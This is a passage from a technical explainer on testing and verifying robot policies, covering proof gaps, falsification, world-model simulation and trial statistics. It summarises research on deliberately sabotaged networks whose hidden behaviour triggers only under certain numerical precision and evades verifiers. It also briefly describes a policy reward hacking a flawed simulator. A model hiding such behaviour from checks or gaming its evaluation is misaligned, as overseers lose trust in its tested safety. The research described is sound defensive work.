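A closed-loop proof is still about a model of the robot. Bak and Tran assumed ideal conditions, but a real drone takes time to respond, which limits their proof that the restricted version of the system is safe. The assumption doesn't weaken their main result, because a drone that crashes even under ideal conditions is not safe.

Even a short delay can make a correct proof useless. Suppose the cart's motor is twice as strong as in the original model, so *x*′ = *x* + *u*. The controller still outputs *u* = −*x*, which takes the cart to the target in a single step, and a verifier would easily prove that it settles there. Now suppose the sensor reading always arrives one step late. If the cart starts at rest at 1, its positions are

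1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …

and it goes back and forth for ever. The network and its proof are unchanged, but the proof was about a cart without a delay.

An engineer who knows about the delay can add the previous position to the model as a second state variable. The verifier would then correctly find that the cart never settles. She can also replace any number she isn't sure of with a range. With no delay, the cart stays between −1 and 1 for any motor strength from 0 to 2, so a single proof can cover every motor up to four times as strong as the original model's 0.5. A limit on disturbances, such as the nudges to the cart, can cover smaller effects that nobody has modelled separately.

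But wider ranges are harder to verify, and they cover only what the engineer has thought of. A verifier also doesn't check that the ranges are right. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the model of the physics is itself a neural network. If such a network has wrongly learned that a mug never slips, a verifier might prove that the robot never drops it.

### When the specification leaves something out

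A proof also covers only what its specification mentions. In the taxiing example, the aircraft fails only if it gets 10 metres or more from the centre line. A controller that weaved up to nine metres to either side would count as safe, although no pilot would accept it.

Researchers may also weaken a specification to make it easier to prove. For robots that move continuously, Li and colleagues leave a small region around the target out of the stability check because the condition is difficult to satisfy there. The proof shows that the robot enters that region and stays there, but not that it comes to rest at the target. That is enough for putting down a mug if the region is a millimetre wide.

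An overly strict specification is easier to notice than an overly weak one, because the verifier may return a counterexample in which an engineer can see that the robot did nothing wrong. If the specification is too weak, the verifier returns "verified" and nobody has a reason to look further. Rereading the specification may not help much, since the people in Siu's experiment usually accepted specifications that allowed their team to lose. A better check is to submit a controller known to be bad. For example, the cart passes the requirement to stay in range even with its motor off, so the requirement doesn't make the cart do anything.

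Verifiers can at least handle fairly detailed specifications. Suppose an arm must move at less than 25 centimetres per second whenever a person is within a metre. Li and colleagues show how to rewrite such a rule as a choice between two conditions:

the person is more than a metre away, or the arm is moving at less than 25 centimetres per second

For each box of states, the verifier only has to prove that at least one condition holds. Engineers can combine many such rules, but each one must be an inequality between quantities in the model, and nobody can yet write a requirement like "the cup is clean" in that form.

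### When the computer calculates differently

The last gap would remain even if the model and the specification were perfect. A verifier usually proves something about a network that calculates with exact numbers, but the robot's computer rounds its results. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, a computer can't represent 16,777,217. If it calculates

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

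from left to right, the 1 disappears and the answer is 0. If it does the subtraction before adding the 1, the answer is 1. A network adds thousands of numbers at each layer, and a graphics processor may add them in a different order from an ordinary one, or even in a different order from one run to the next.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether floating-point error could make a proof wrong. They used two image classifiers and MIPVerify, a verifier meant to give exact answers. For 32 images per classifier, MIPVerify had certified that no pixel changes within a small limit would alter the network's answer. They darkened each image until MIPVerify only just certified it. Then they searched for a change within the same limit that altered the answer on a real computer.

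They tried five ways of carrying out the network's calculations and found such a change in 82 of 320 cases. They succeeded in 8 of 64 cases with one method on a graphics processor, and in 32 of 64 with a faster method that had larger rounding errors. Nobody had tampered with these networks, but the researchers had deliberately looked for images at the very edge of what MIPVerify would certify.

Loose bounds helped here. CROWN, an earlier relative of α,β-CROWN, certified 29 of the 32 original images of handwritten digits but none of the darkened ones, because its over-approximations left a margin for error. Jia and Rinard could still get a wrong result from it, but only with a network they had built for the purpose.

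In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built image classifiers with hidden behaviour that appears only if the computer uses a certain precision or adds numbers in a certain order. On a graphics processor, one of these networks classified 98.11% of images correctly when it received ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it received them one at a time.

Szász and colleagues then tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including three of β-CROWN, one of the methods behind α,β-CROWN. All ten detected the easiest of three networks whose behaviour depends on the order of addition, but none detected the hardest. That network never misbehaved in the eight computing environments they tried, but they argue that a sound verifier should still have caught it, because other environments might trigger the misbehaviour. None of the ten detected the behaviour that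 depends on precision.

All these experiments used image classifiers. Many controllers should be less sensitive to ordinary rounding, because a tiny change can flip a classifier's answer to another class but usually changes a motor command only slightly. If rounding moves the cart by up to a millionth of a metre at each step, the cart still ends up within two millionths of a metre of its target. Controllers that choose from a fixed list are more vulnerable to rounding. ACAS Xu picks one of a few pieces of advice, and OpenVLA picks each number from 256 allowed values, so a rounding error could change either one's choice.

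This argument doesn't apply to sabotaged networks, where the attacker can make the hidden change in behaviour as large as they like. This exception matters most to people who download a network from a stranger and rely on a verifier to check whether it is safe.

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly stricter requirement than necessary, to leave a margin for rounding error, gives no guarantee unless someone has also bounded that error. A verifier can calculate such a bound by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, but the bound has to match the software that the robot uses.

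Another remedy is to restrict a network's numbers so that rounding errors can't matter. Suppose every exact result has to be a multiple of 0.01, and the computer's error is always below 0.004. If the computer gets 0.3237, the exact result must be 0.32, so rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error. Jia and Rinard note that researchers have done much less work on training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones.

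Szász and colleagues think a practical verifier will have to make strong assumptions about the robot's computer. If the computer always adds the same numbers in the same order, a verifier can use that order, with the same precision and rounding rules, and its bounds will hold for the deployed network. An engineer who relies on such a proof would have to rerun the verifier after changing the processor or installing a software update that changes the order of the additions.

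## How can testing find failures before the robot meets them?

A robot arm at Google DeepMind learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations to grasp objects that lay in many different places on a table. It succeeded in about 65% of its attempts. Its success rate fell to about 10% when researchers changed the height of the table by a few centimetres, but hardly changed when a person stood closer to the table than anyone had during training. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (*Predictive Red Teaming*, 2025) point out that one might plausibly have expected the person to affect the robot more than the table's height, since the objects' positions had varied so much in training.

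Trying every change on the real robot would take a long time, and some of the tests could hurt somebody, so researchers look for failures in simulations, edited photographs and generated videos. These methods work on large camera-based policies that verifiers can't handle, but they don't prove that a controller is safe.

### Searching for a violation

Falsification treats the search for a failure as an optimisation problem. An engineer turns the specification into a score that is positive while the robot satisfies it and negative once the robot violates it. A program then looks for conditions that lower the score. If the mug robot must keep its elbow at least 5 cm from a glass, the score for a rollout could be

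score = smallest distance between elbow and glass − 5 cm

A rollout scores 7 if the elbow's closest distance to the glass is 12 cm, and −2 if it is 3 cm.

The program changes the scene, simulates a rollout and compares the scores. If moving the glass 2 cm to the left lowers the score from 7 to 4, the program moves it further left next. A pass-or-fail test would have returned "pass" both times, giving the program no basis for choosing a direction.

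When a specification has several requirements, the program uses the lowest of their scores, because violating one requirement violates the whole specification. If the robot only has to meet one of two conditions, the program uses the higher score. For example, a rule might require that a person be more than 100 cm away or that the arm move at less than 25 cm per second. With the person 80 cm away and the arm moving at 20 cm per second, the two scores are −20 and 5, so the rule's score is 5 and the robot is obeying it. Since one score measures distance and the other speed, the engineer has to decide how many centimetres matter as much as one centimetre per second, and a bad choice can misdirect the search.

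Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN also search for counterexamples, but they need a formula for every part of the loop. A falsifier only has to run the simulation and read the score, so the policy can be a network with billions of parameters. Cyranka's group used an evolutionary search of this kind to find bad starting states for the pendulum. But a falsifier can miss a violation if it stops at a scene where every small change raises the score, even though a larger change would lower it.

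For a walking robot, the search can cover a series of disturbances instead of a single starting scene. If a tester can push the robot from any of eight directions at each of ten moments, there are more than a billion possible series. A robot that withstands each push separately might still fall if every push arrives while it is recovering from the last. Random pushes would rarely have the right timing, but a search can improve the timing gradually by scoring how close the robot came to tipping over. The tester has to limit the force, because any robot falls if pushed hard enough. The tester also has to try the series found by the search on the real robot, which may recover slightly faster or slower than the simulated one.

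### Training a network to find weaknesses

In *RoboFail*, Sagar and Senanayake (2024) trained a second network to search for failures. It could make any of 20 changes to a simulated scene, such as turning the table green or the cube red, and the policy then attempted its task in the altered scene. They trained the searching network with reinforcement learning, giving it 1,000 points if the policy failed and a small penalty if it succeeded. They tested policies with several kinds of input, including images, joint positions and language, and found that small changes to the scene often made them fail. One policy that worked in its training scene failed when the table was red.

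After training, the searching network assigns a probability to each of the 20 changes, which Sagar and Senanayake interpret as the likelihood that the change causes a failure. But the probabilities always add up to 100%, so a policy that fails under every change would get about 5% for each, as could a policy that never fails. Sagar and Senanayake warn that a low probability for one change doesn't necessarily mean failure is unlikely, and that very poor policies tend to produce even distributions.

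The probabilities can also exaggerate small differences. If one change causes failure 90% of the time and another 80%, a network trained to collect points will tend towards always choosing the first, even though the second is nearly as dangerous. So RoboFail can rank a policy's weaknesses, but it can't measure how often each one causes failure.

An engineer with only 20 changes to test could simulate each one 50 times, which would take 1,000 rollouts and give an actual failure rate for every change. A learned search makes more sense when changes can be combined, since 20 changes that can each be on or off produce over a million scenes.

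### Predicting failure from edited photographs

RoboFail needs a simulator, and Majumdar and colleagues say building an accurate one for a camera-based policy can take months. Their method, RoboART, uses edited photographs and never runs the policy under the changed conditions.

RoboART starts with photographs of ordinary scenes, taken at the start of demonstrations that the policy didn't train on. An image-editing model changes one thing in each photograph, following a written instruction such as adding a person close to the table. It makes four versions, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects them all. Majumdar and colleagues collected 100 edited scenes for each condition.

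The next step measures how far each edited scene is from the policy's training data. The policy converts its camera images, the arm's position and the choice of object into a list of numbers, from which it computes its actions. RoboART compares the list *a* for an edited scene with the list *b* for a training scene using

distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, so the distance is 0 if they point the same way. A scene's score is its average distance from the most similar training scenes. RoboART used the five most similar scenes for one policy and the ten most similar for another.

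RoboART then counts a scene as abnormal if it exceeds a threshold. The policies failed in about 35% of ordinary attempts, so Majumdar and colleagues used conformal prediction to choose a threshold that about 35% of ordinary scenes exceed. The predicted success rate for a new condition is the share of its edited scenes below the threshold. If 90 of 100 edited scenes with a different table height are above it, the predicted success rate is 10%.

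This isn't guaranteed to work. The threshold makes the number of abnormal scenes match the number of failures under ordinary conditions, but the abnormal scenes may not be the ones where the robot fails. Majumdar and colleagues therefore treated the link between distance and failure as a hypothesis and tested it on the real robot.

The researchers tested two diffusion policies, a plain one and a hybrid that could also use a conventional motion planner for part of a movement. The 12 conditions were red, green and blue lighting, red, green and blue table backgrounds, four distracting objects (a black bin, a white bin, a laptop and a candle), a person near the table, and a different table height. Each policy made at least 20 real-world attempts in each condition, for more than 500 in total.

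| | Hybrid policy | Plain policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, edited photographs | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation, edited photographs | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error, real photographs | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Rank correlation, real photographs | 0.6 | 0.8 |

An error of 0.10 means, for example, that RoboART predicted 40% success when the robot achieved 50%. The rank correlation would be 1 if RoboART put all 12 conditions in the right order and about 0 if it ordered them at random.

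Majumdar and colleagues consider both errors for edited photographs to be roughly what chance would produce with about 20 attempts per condition. That is true for the hybrid policy, but the plain policy's error of 0.19 is larger than that. Chance makes a success rate measured over 20 attempts wrong by at most about 0.09 on average, so part of the plain policy's error comes from the predictions themselves.

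RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table's height would hurt the hybrid policy far more than adding a person would. It also correctly predicted that the plain policy would be more vulnerable than the hybrid one to blue light and a different table height. The studies of VLAs' internals lacked confirmed predictions like these, which are based on a policy's activations. However, RoboART doesn't explain the failures, because it uses the activations without interpreting them. People also chose the 12 conditions, so RoboART can't predict failures under conditions that nobody thought of.

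One possible explanation for the puzzle is that a table at a new height requires an arm movement that isn't in the demonstrations, while a person standing nearby doesn't change the correct movement. This fits the evidence that diffusion policies replay their training movements, but that evidence comes from much smaller datasets. An engineer who thought of this explanation might have predicted the result without RoboART. Majumdar and colleagues didn't test how well people can predict such failures, so it isn't clear how much RoboART improves on an informed guess.

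They did show that the predictions can guide training. They recorded about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where RoboART predicted that the hybrid policy would do worst: blue light, a blue background and a different table height. After further training, the policy's success rate was two to seven times as high as before in these conditions, and two to five times as high under the other colours of light and background, for which there were no new demonstrations. However, these gains might not depend on using RoboART to choose the conditions. Testing this would require a comparison with the gains from three conditions chosen at random.

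RoboART's edited photographs have visible flaws. Changing the colour of the light doesn't change the shadows, and because the method edits the overhead and wrist images separately, an added object can have a different shape in each. But the errors were no smaller when Majumdar and colleagues used real photographs of the changed scenes, so the editing may not be the main problem. (They had only about 20 real photographs per condition, which made those predictions noisier.)

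Choosing the settings is a more practical difficulty. The researchers used different numbers of training scenes for the two policies, and the accuracy for the plain policy depended on that number. Someone who wants to avoid testing a third policy on a robot would have no robot results to help them choose.

RoboART also can't predict failures caused by changes the camera doesn't show. For example, a full mug may look the same as an empty one but be too heavy for the grip. And it uses only the first moment of each rollout, so it can't detect a problem that starts when the arm moves.

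### Running a policy inside a generated video

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after a given action. To test a policy, engineers give it a starting image and pass its actions to the world model. The world model generates the next images, the policy responds to them, and the cycle repeats until the rollout ends. Engineers can test the policy in a closed loop this way without building the scene by hand.

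In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Veo 2, a Google DeepMind video generator, to a two-armed robot. They trained it further on robot recordings until it could turn a starting image and a series of robot poses into matching video for four cameras. They then compared its predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

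Researchers used generated videos to test eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy in ordinary scenes, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained spelling mistakes or were in Spanish. People watched each eight-second video and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The resulting success rates ranked the eight versions accurately but were lower than the real ones. A developer could use these predictions to choose a version but not to tell a customer how often it will fail.

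Choromanski and colleagues also used an image editor to alter the starting scene by changing the background with a coloured cloth, adding an unfamiliar soft toy or introducing a new object to handle. They recreated these scenes with real objects. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the world model predicted that small and large toys would reduce the success rate least, a new background more, and a new object to handle most. The order was the same in the real trials, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. With new objects to handle, every policy did so badly that it was hard to tell which was best.

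The videos also showed what triggered one kind of failure and what the policy did when it failed. When the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy went for a banana instead. Choromanski and colleagues found that in many of the failures with unfamiliar objects, the robot went for something more familiar.

The researchers generated safety-test scenes that each contained a hazard and an instruction the robot could carry out safely or dangerously. They left out requests such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a separate filter could refuse those before the policy ran. In one scene the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", and in the generated video the gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first moving a pair of scissors out of the way. The researchers recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved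 in the same unsafe ways.

This is good evidence that a world model can reveal dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. But Choromanski and colleagues give examples and don't report how many predicted dangers they tried to reproduce or how many turned out to be real. An engineer therefore can't tell how often such a warning would be false, or how many dangers the videos missed.

### Why a high correlation can mislead

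Two world models from 2026 have even higher correlations with real results. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight openly released policies in 4,186 generated rollouts of 30 seconds each. The rollouts started from the first images of real trials in RoboArena, a benchmark that compares policies on real robots. GPT-4o, a language model, scored each video from 0 to 5. The policies' average scores correlated at 0.989 with their RoboArena results, and the whole test took 100 hours of graphics processor time.

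A world model's errors can compound, like those of an imitation-learning policy. The model learns from real images, but in use it builds on images it generated itself, so small flaws can grow. Jeon and colleagues reduced this problem by training the model partly on its own slightly flawed images. They kept some real images in the training data because other methods that relied on generated images produced believable videos in which the robot followed its commands less closely.

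The correlation also depends on how one scores the videos. RoboWorld gives a policy partial credit for progress made before the simulation broke down, which is fairer to the policy. With plain success rates, the correlation was only 0.901. For eight policies, a standard 95% confidence interval around 0.901 runs from about 0.54 to 0.98.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model called HF-WM and compares its predictions for six policies with 90 real sessions per policy. The predictions and real results had a correlation of 0.983, and the predicted success rates were off by 2.4 percentage points on average. However, HF-WM received the policy's sequence of actions for each session, apparently as recorded on the real robot. It had to predict what those actions would do, but not how the policy would react to the generated images. Engineers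 can't use recorded actions to test a scene the robot hasn't met, because none exist for that scene.

A correlation measures how closely points on a graph follow a straight line, so it can be high even if every prediction is wrong. If a world model predicted exactly half the real success rate for every policy, the correlation would be 1. The Veo study had a milder version of this problem.

The correlation also depends on how different the policies are. Suppose eight policies have real success rates of 10%, 20%, and so on up to 80%, and a world model is wrong by five points each time, half the time too high and half too low. The correlation can still be about 0.98. Now suppose the same world model, with errors of the same size, has to compare four good policies:

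| Policy | Real success rate | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55% |
| B | 52% | 47% |
| C | 54% | 49% |
| D | 56% | 61% |

The correlation falls to 0.41, and the world model ranks the worst policy second. Developers often face this kind of choice between versions that differ only slightly.

A new policy may also differ from the ones that researchers used to check the world model. The eight policies in the Veo study were all versions of one model, so they may behave similarly. If a new policy pushes objects into place instead of lifting them, its simulated success will depend on how well the world model predicts sliding and friction, which the earlier policies may have barely tested. The correlation is evidence about new policies only if the world model's errors affect them in the same way as the earlier ones.

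### Failures that simulators miss

World models are least reliable when the robot touches something. Jeon and colleagues found that their generated scenes were usually stable until the robot made contact, after which an object might fall apart or turn into an unrealistic shape. Choromanski and colleagues show a video in which a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Many real failures, such as failed grasps, also happen during contact. A world model that gets contact wrong may miss a slip that would happen in reality or predict one that wouldn't.

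World models may also make failures look like successes, because most robot recordings show successful attempts. Tu and colleagues tested six earlier models on 100 successful and 100 failed rollouts and found that the generated videos were generally less accurate for the failed ones. They suggest that the models drift towards outcomes that resemble success. In an early version of their own model, a cup stayed in the air after the gripper let go of it.

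To correct this, they altered the actions in successful recordings, for example by making the gripper reopen too early. They had no real videos of what would happen after the altered actions, so they used reinforcement learning to reward generated videos that followed those actions and looked physically plausible. Both rewards were necessary. When they rewarded only plausibility, the model tended to generate scenes in which almost nothing moved, or believable movements that contradicted the commands.

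They measured the result with another network, which estimates the robot's actions from a generated video. The error is the difference between these estimates and the actual commands:

| World model | Error, successful rollouts | Error, failed rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR (best earlier model) | 0.445 | 0.712 |
| HF-WM before training on altered actions | 0.334 | 0.376 |
| HF-WM after that training | 0.328 | 0.336 |

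The training on altered actions nearly closed the remaining gap between successes and failures. But most of the improvement over OSCAR came earlier, when Tu and colleagues trained the model on recordings of robots and human hands.

A video can look believable throughout and still show something impossible. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a sequence of images that fits together and a consistent underlying world. If the arm briefly hides a mug and the mug reappears with its handle on the other side, each image may follow smoothly from the one before, but the policy now has to grasp a different mug. Longer rollouts give such errors more chances to occur, and the rollouts in these studies lasted at most 30 seconds.

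Automatic scoring can hide failures too. Jeon and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with human scores for about 100 rollouts and found GPT-4o's roughly one point higher on average. It sometimes scored a rollout as a success or near-success when the scene had hardly changed. If it inflates every policy's scores equally, the ranking stays the same, but an engineer using the scores to look for failures will miss some.

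Rare failures would be hard to find even in a perfect simulator. RoboWorld ran 4,186 rollouts, or about 520 per policy. If a policy fails dangerously once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of seeing that failure in 520 rollouts is only about 5%. Falsification could find it sooner by searching for the conditions that cause it, but only if the simulator can represent those conditions. For example, a world model may never generate a mug's handle snapping off if its training data doesn't include that event.

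Editing the starting image can add an unusual setting, but it doesn't ensure that the world model correctly predicts what happens there. Jeon and colleagues turned ordinary scenes into eight extreme ones, including a mine tunnel, a disaster site and the inside of a spacecraft. The policies' scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with their RoboArena results. But the RoboArena trials didn't take place in mines or spacecraft, so the correlation can't confirm the predictions for those places. The policies might rank the same there, or the world model may be leaving out what makes those places difficult. It learned from recordings of robots on Earth, so it will probably show a cup dropped in a spacecraft falling to the floor instead of floating.

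The simulator's mistakes may even raise a policy's score. For example, a world model might show a mug as grasped whenever the gripper closes within a centimetre of it. A policy that usually stops a centimetre short will then do well in the videos but drop or miss mugs in reality. If a developer tests 100 versions and keeps the one with the highest score, that version is more likely than the others to have been helped by such errors. Training a policy inside the world model could make this worse, because reinforcement learning would reward the policy for closing its gripper too early, which is a case of reward hacking.

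A falsifier searches for the lowest scores, so it may find errors in the simulation, such as a cup that falls apart at a touch, instead of faults in the policy. Engineers therefore need to try to reproduce these failures on a real robot, as Choromanski and colleagues did with the scissors and the hand. They also need to run real trials of some scenes where the simulator predicted success, to find failures it missed. These trials can also help them correct the simulator's predicted success rates.

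## How many trials justify trust in a success rate?

Real trials take people and time, so researchers usually run only a few. Suppose the mug robot succeeds in all of its first 20 attempts in a real kitchen. Its observed failure rate is zero, but a robot that fails one in ten attempts on average would still have a 12% chance of 20 successes in a row.

### When nothing has failed

If a policy fails with probability *p* in each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as their upper bound the failure rate that brings this chance down to 5%:

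*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Attempts without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 95% applies to the method rather than to any particular robot. Testers who always calculate the bound this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time.

Safety claims usually concern dangerous failures per hour instead of failures per attempt. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate *r*, the chance of running for *T* hours without one is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. To support, with 95% confidence, a claim of fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, a scale used in machinery safety standards, a robot would have to run for about three million hours, or 340 years, without one. A hundred robots could accumulate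 those hours in about three and a half years, but a single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

### When some attempts fail

In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) tested a diffusion policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. Its training scenes had nothing else on the table. The policy succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts when the other objects on the table were not red, but in 4 of 50 when a second red object was in view. In most of those 46 failures, it did not grasp the cup.

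The standard way to put a lower limit on a success rate is the Clopper-Pearson bound. For 38 successes in 50 trials, the bound is the success rate at which a policy would get 38 or more successes 5% of the time. That rate is 64.0%, well below the observed 76%.

The Clopper-Pearson bound is slightly too cautious. Because successes come in whole numbers, its error rate can't be exactly 5% and is usually lower. Vincent and colleagues use an alternative that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. This fills the gaps between whole numbers, and no other bound with the same error rate is tighter on average. Their lower bounds were 64.1% for the 38 successes and 3.5% for the four. An owner who needs a success rate of 60% could accept the robot in the first setting but not in the second.

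Because the bound depends on a random number, two testers with identical results can report different limits. For 38 successes in 50 trials, the bound can be anywhere from 64.0% to 66.2%. A tester who draws several random numbers and reports the highest bound loses the guarantee. Randomizing raises the bound by only about one percentage point on average here, though the gain is larger with fewer trials.

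Vincent and colleagues calculated 100 bounds on the success rate for each of five simulated tasks, using 40 rollouts per bound. The bounds held in 90% to 97% of cases, close to the intended 95%. The raw success rate, which most papers report, was too optimistic about half the time.

### Telling two policies apart

Developers often care more about whether a new version of a policy beats the old one than about its exact success rate. Comparing two versions usually takes more trials than measuring one, because chance affects both scores. Suppose the old policy succeeds 60% of the time and the new one 70%. If a developer tries each 20 times, the old policy has about a one in five chance of scoring higher.

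A standard formula gives the number of trials that each policy needs:

*n* = [1.96 √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / 0.1² ≈ 356

The 0.65 is the average of the two success rates. Using 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference between equally good policies to 5%, and using 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the policies, 0.1, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials. Telling a 60% success rate from a 65% one takes about 1,470 trials per policy.

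A developer who keeps running trials until the difference between two policies looks convincing raises her risk of a false result. Suppose the policies are equally good, and she applies a test with a 5% error rate after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials. The chance that at least one of the five tests shows a difference is about 14%. With an ordinary test, she has to fix the number of trials in advance and test once, even if the answer is obvious halfway through.

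Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the results. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one called STEP. The tester first sets a maximum number of trials, such as 500, and an acceptable error rate, such as 5%. STEP spreads the 5% evenly over the 500 steps, allowing 0.01% at each. Before the first trial, a program works out which pairs of success counts are convincing enough to stop the test at each step.

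In one experiment, two versions of a policy each tried to fold a towel 50 times on a real two-armed robot. The version with less training succeeded 56% of the time and the other 92%. With a maximum of 500 trials, the sequential test STEP would have stopped after 23 trials of each version. Across three simulated tasks, STEP needed a total of 392 trials per policy, compared with 554 and 578 for two existing sequential tests.

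Even with STEP, small differences take many trials to detect. Snyder and colleagues also had two openly released policies, OpenVLA and Octo, put a carrot on a plate 100 times each. OpenVLA succeeded 76% of the time and Octo 68%, but none of the sequential tests could establish which was better. The tests also couldn't show whether Octo did worse when distracting objects were more common, though its observed success rate fell to 59%. Snyder and colleagues estimate that about 500 trials would settle either question if the true rates match the observed ones.

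### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

Simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator may consistently score a policy too high or too low. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct this error by running some scenes both in simulation and on the real robot. Their method, SureSim, calculates

estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

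The first average covers many simulated scenes, and the second covers only the scenes tested both in simulation and on the real robot. Suppose the simulated success rate is 70% over 1,000 scenes. The real robot is also tested in 60 of those scenes, where it succeeds 50% of the time and the simulated robot succeeds 65% of the time. The correction is −15 points, which lowers the estimate from 70% to 55%.

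The correction removes any constant error in the simulator, so only errors that vary from scene to scene are a problem. Simulation helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores are equally spread out, their correlation across scenes must be above 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method with a Franka arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using software that builds a 3D model from one photograph. They first measured how well a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate handled other objects. Real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 18.7 to about 16 percentage points, which reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just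 over 20%.

Without the hardest of π0's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation saved no real trials. Simulation showed that one position was harder than the rest but didn't predict the smaller differences among the other three. More simulation wouldn't have helped, because the real trials limit how precisely the correction can be estimated.

The guarantee assumes that the paired scenes are a random sample of the scenes the estimate is meant to cover, and that the extra simulated scenes come from the same mixture. The experiment only approximates these conditions. The extra objects came from an online collection of 3D models, and Badithela and colleagues removed those that didn't resemble any of the real objects. They explain that no large collection of real objects with matching models exists yet.

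They suggest replacing hand-built simulators with world models, which would make new scenes quicker to set up. With either kind of simulator, a failure that it can't represent could be found only in the few real trials.

### What the formulas assume

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, that conditions stay the same, and that the policy doesn't change. Robot trials often break all three assumptions.

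Trials are not independent if they share something that affects the outcome, such as the starting scene. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements, five times each. Both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. In the extreme case where the arrangement alone decides the outcome, a policy that succeeds ten times from each of five arrangements has 50 successes but only five independent results. The upper bound on its failure rate for new arrangements is then 45%, not 5.8%. Snyder and colleagues used five arrangements ten times each in the towel experiment, so their result applies most directly to those five.

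Conditions can change without anyone noticing. One of the shirt-folding policies had succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four of the arrangements. After somebody reorganised the laboratory, it failed in all eight attempts from the same four. If its success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. Kress-Gazit and colleagues could detect the change because they had recorded the arrangements and reproduced them. Vincent and colleagues mention a more ordinary cause, a sunset that changes the light between rollouts.

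A success rate measured before a policy is retrained may not hold afterward, because more training can introduce new failures. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), a Toyota Research Institute study, describes a policy trained on hundreds of tasks. After further training on turning a cup upside down, it did substantially worse at that task in simulation. In 89 of 200 rollouts after this training, the robot never left its starting position.

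Picking the best of several versions causes a subtler error. If a developer tests ten versions 20 times each, and all have a true success rate of 60%, the highest score will average about 76%. She needs to run new trials of the top-scoring version to estimate its true success rate.

### How researchers run their trials

Vincent and colleagues write that researchers commonly use fewer than 50 rollouts, while Snyder and colleagues give a typical range of 10 to 60 and Badithela and colleagues give 20 to 40. Kress-Gazit and colleagues write that many papers don't define success. When three of these researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down, two called it a failure and one called it a success.

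They recommend that researchers write down detailed criteria beforehand, alternate between policies within a session, and keep the scorer from knowing which policy is running. A scorer who hopes the new policy will win might otherwise judge unclear trials in its favor. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) describes a similar procedure, with anonymous policies in shuffled order and breaks to reduce the operator's fatigue.

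The Toyota study is a good model for doing this on a large scale. The team ran 1,800 real trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition. For each starting scene, the evaluator tried every policy once, in random order and without knowing which was which. To reproduce the scene, the evaluator moved the objects until the live camera picture matched a stored image laid over it. Other people later checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts, including some from earlier rounds of testing, and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of cases.

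The team reports that it found a mistake in how it had prepared some of the training data only after the trials were over. It also reports that it limited the risk of false differences within each task but not across all tasks, so a few of the differences on single tasks may be due to chance.

A buyer can't use even a study this careful to predict how often a robot will fail at home. The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates of around 50%, because policies that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail are difficult to compare. It therefore treats the comparisons as its main result and warns that the success rates depend heavily on how hard the tasks are.

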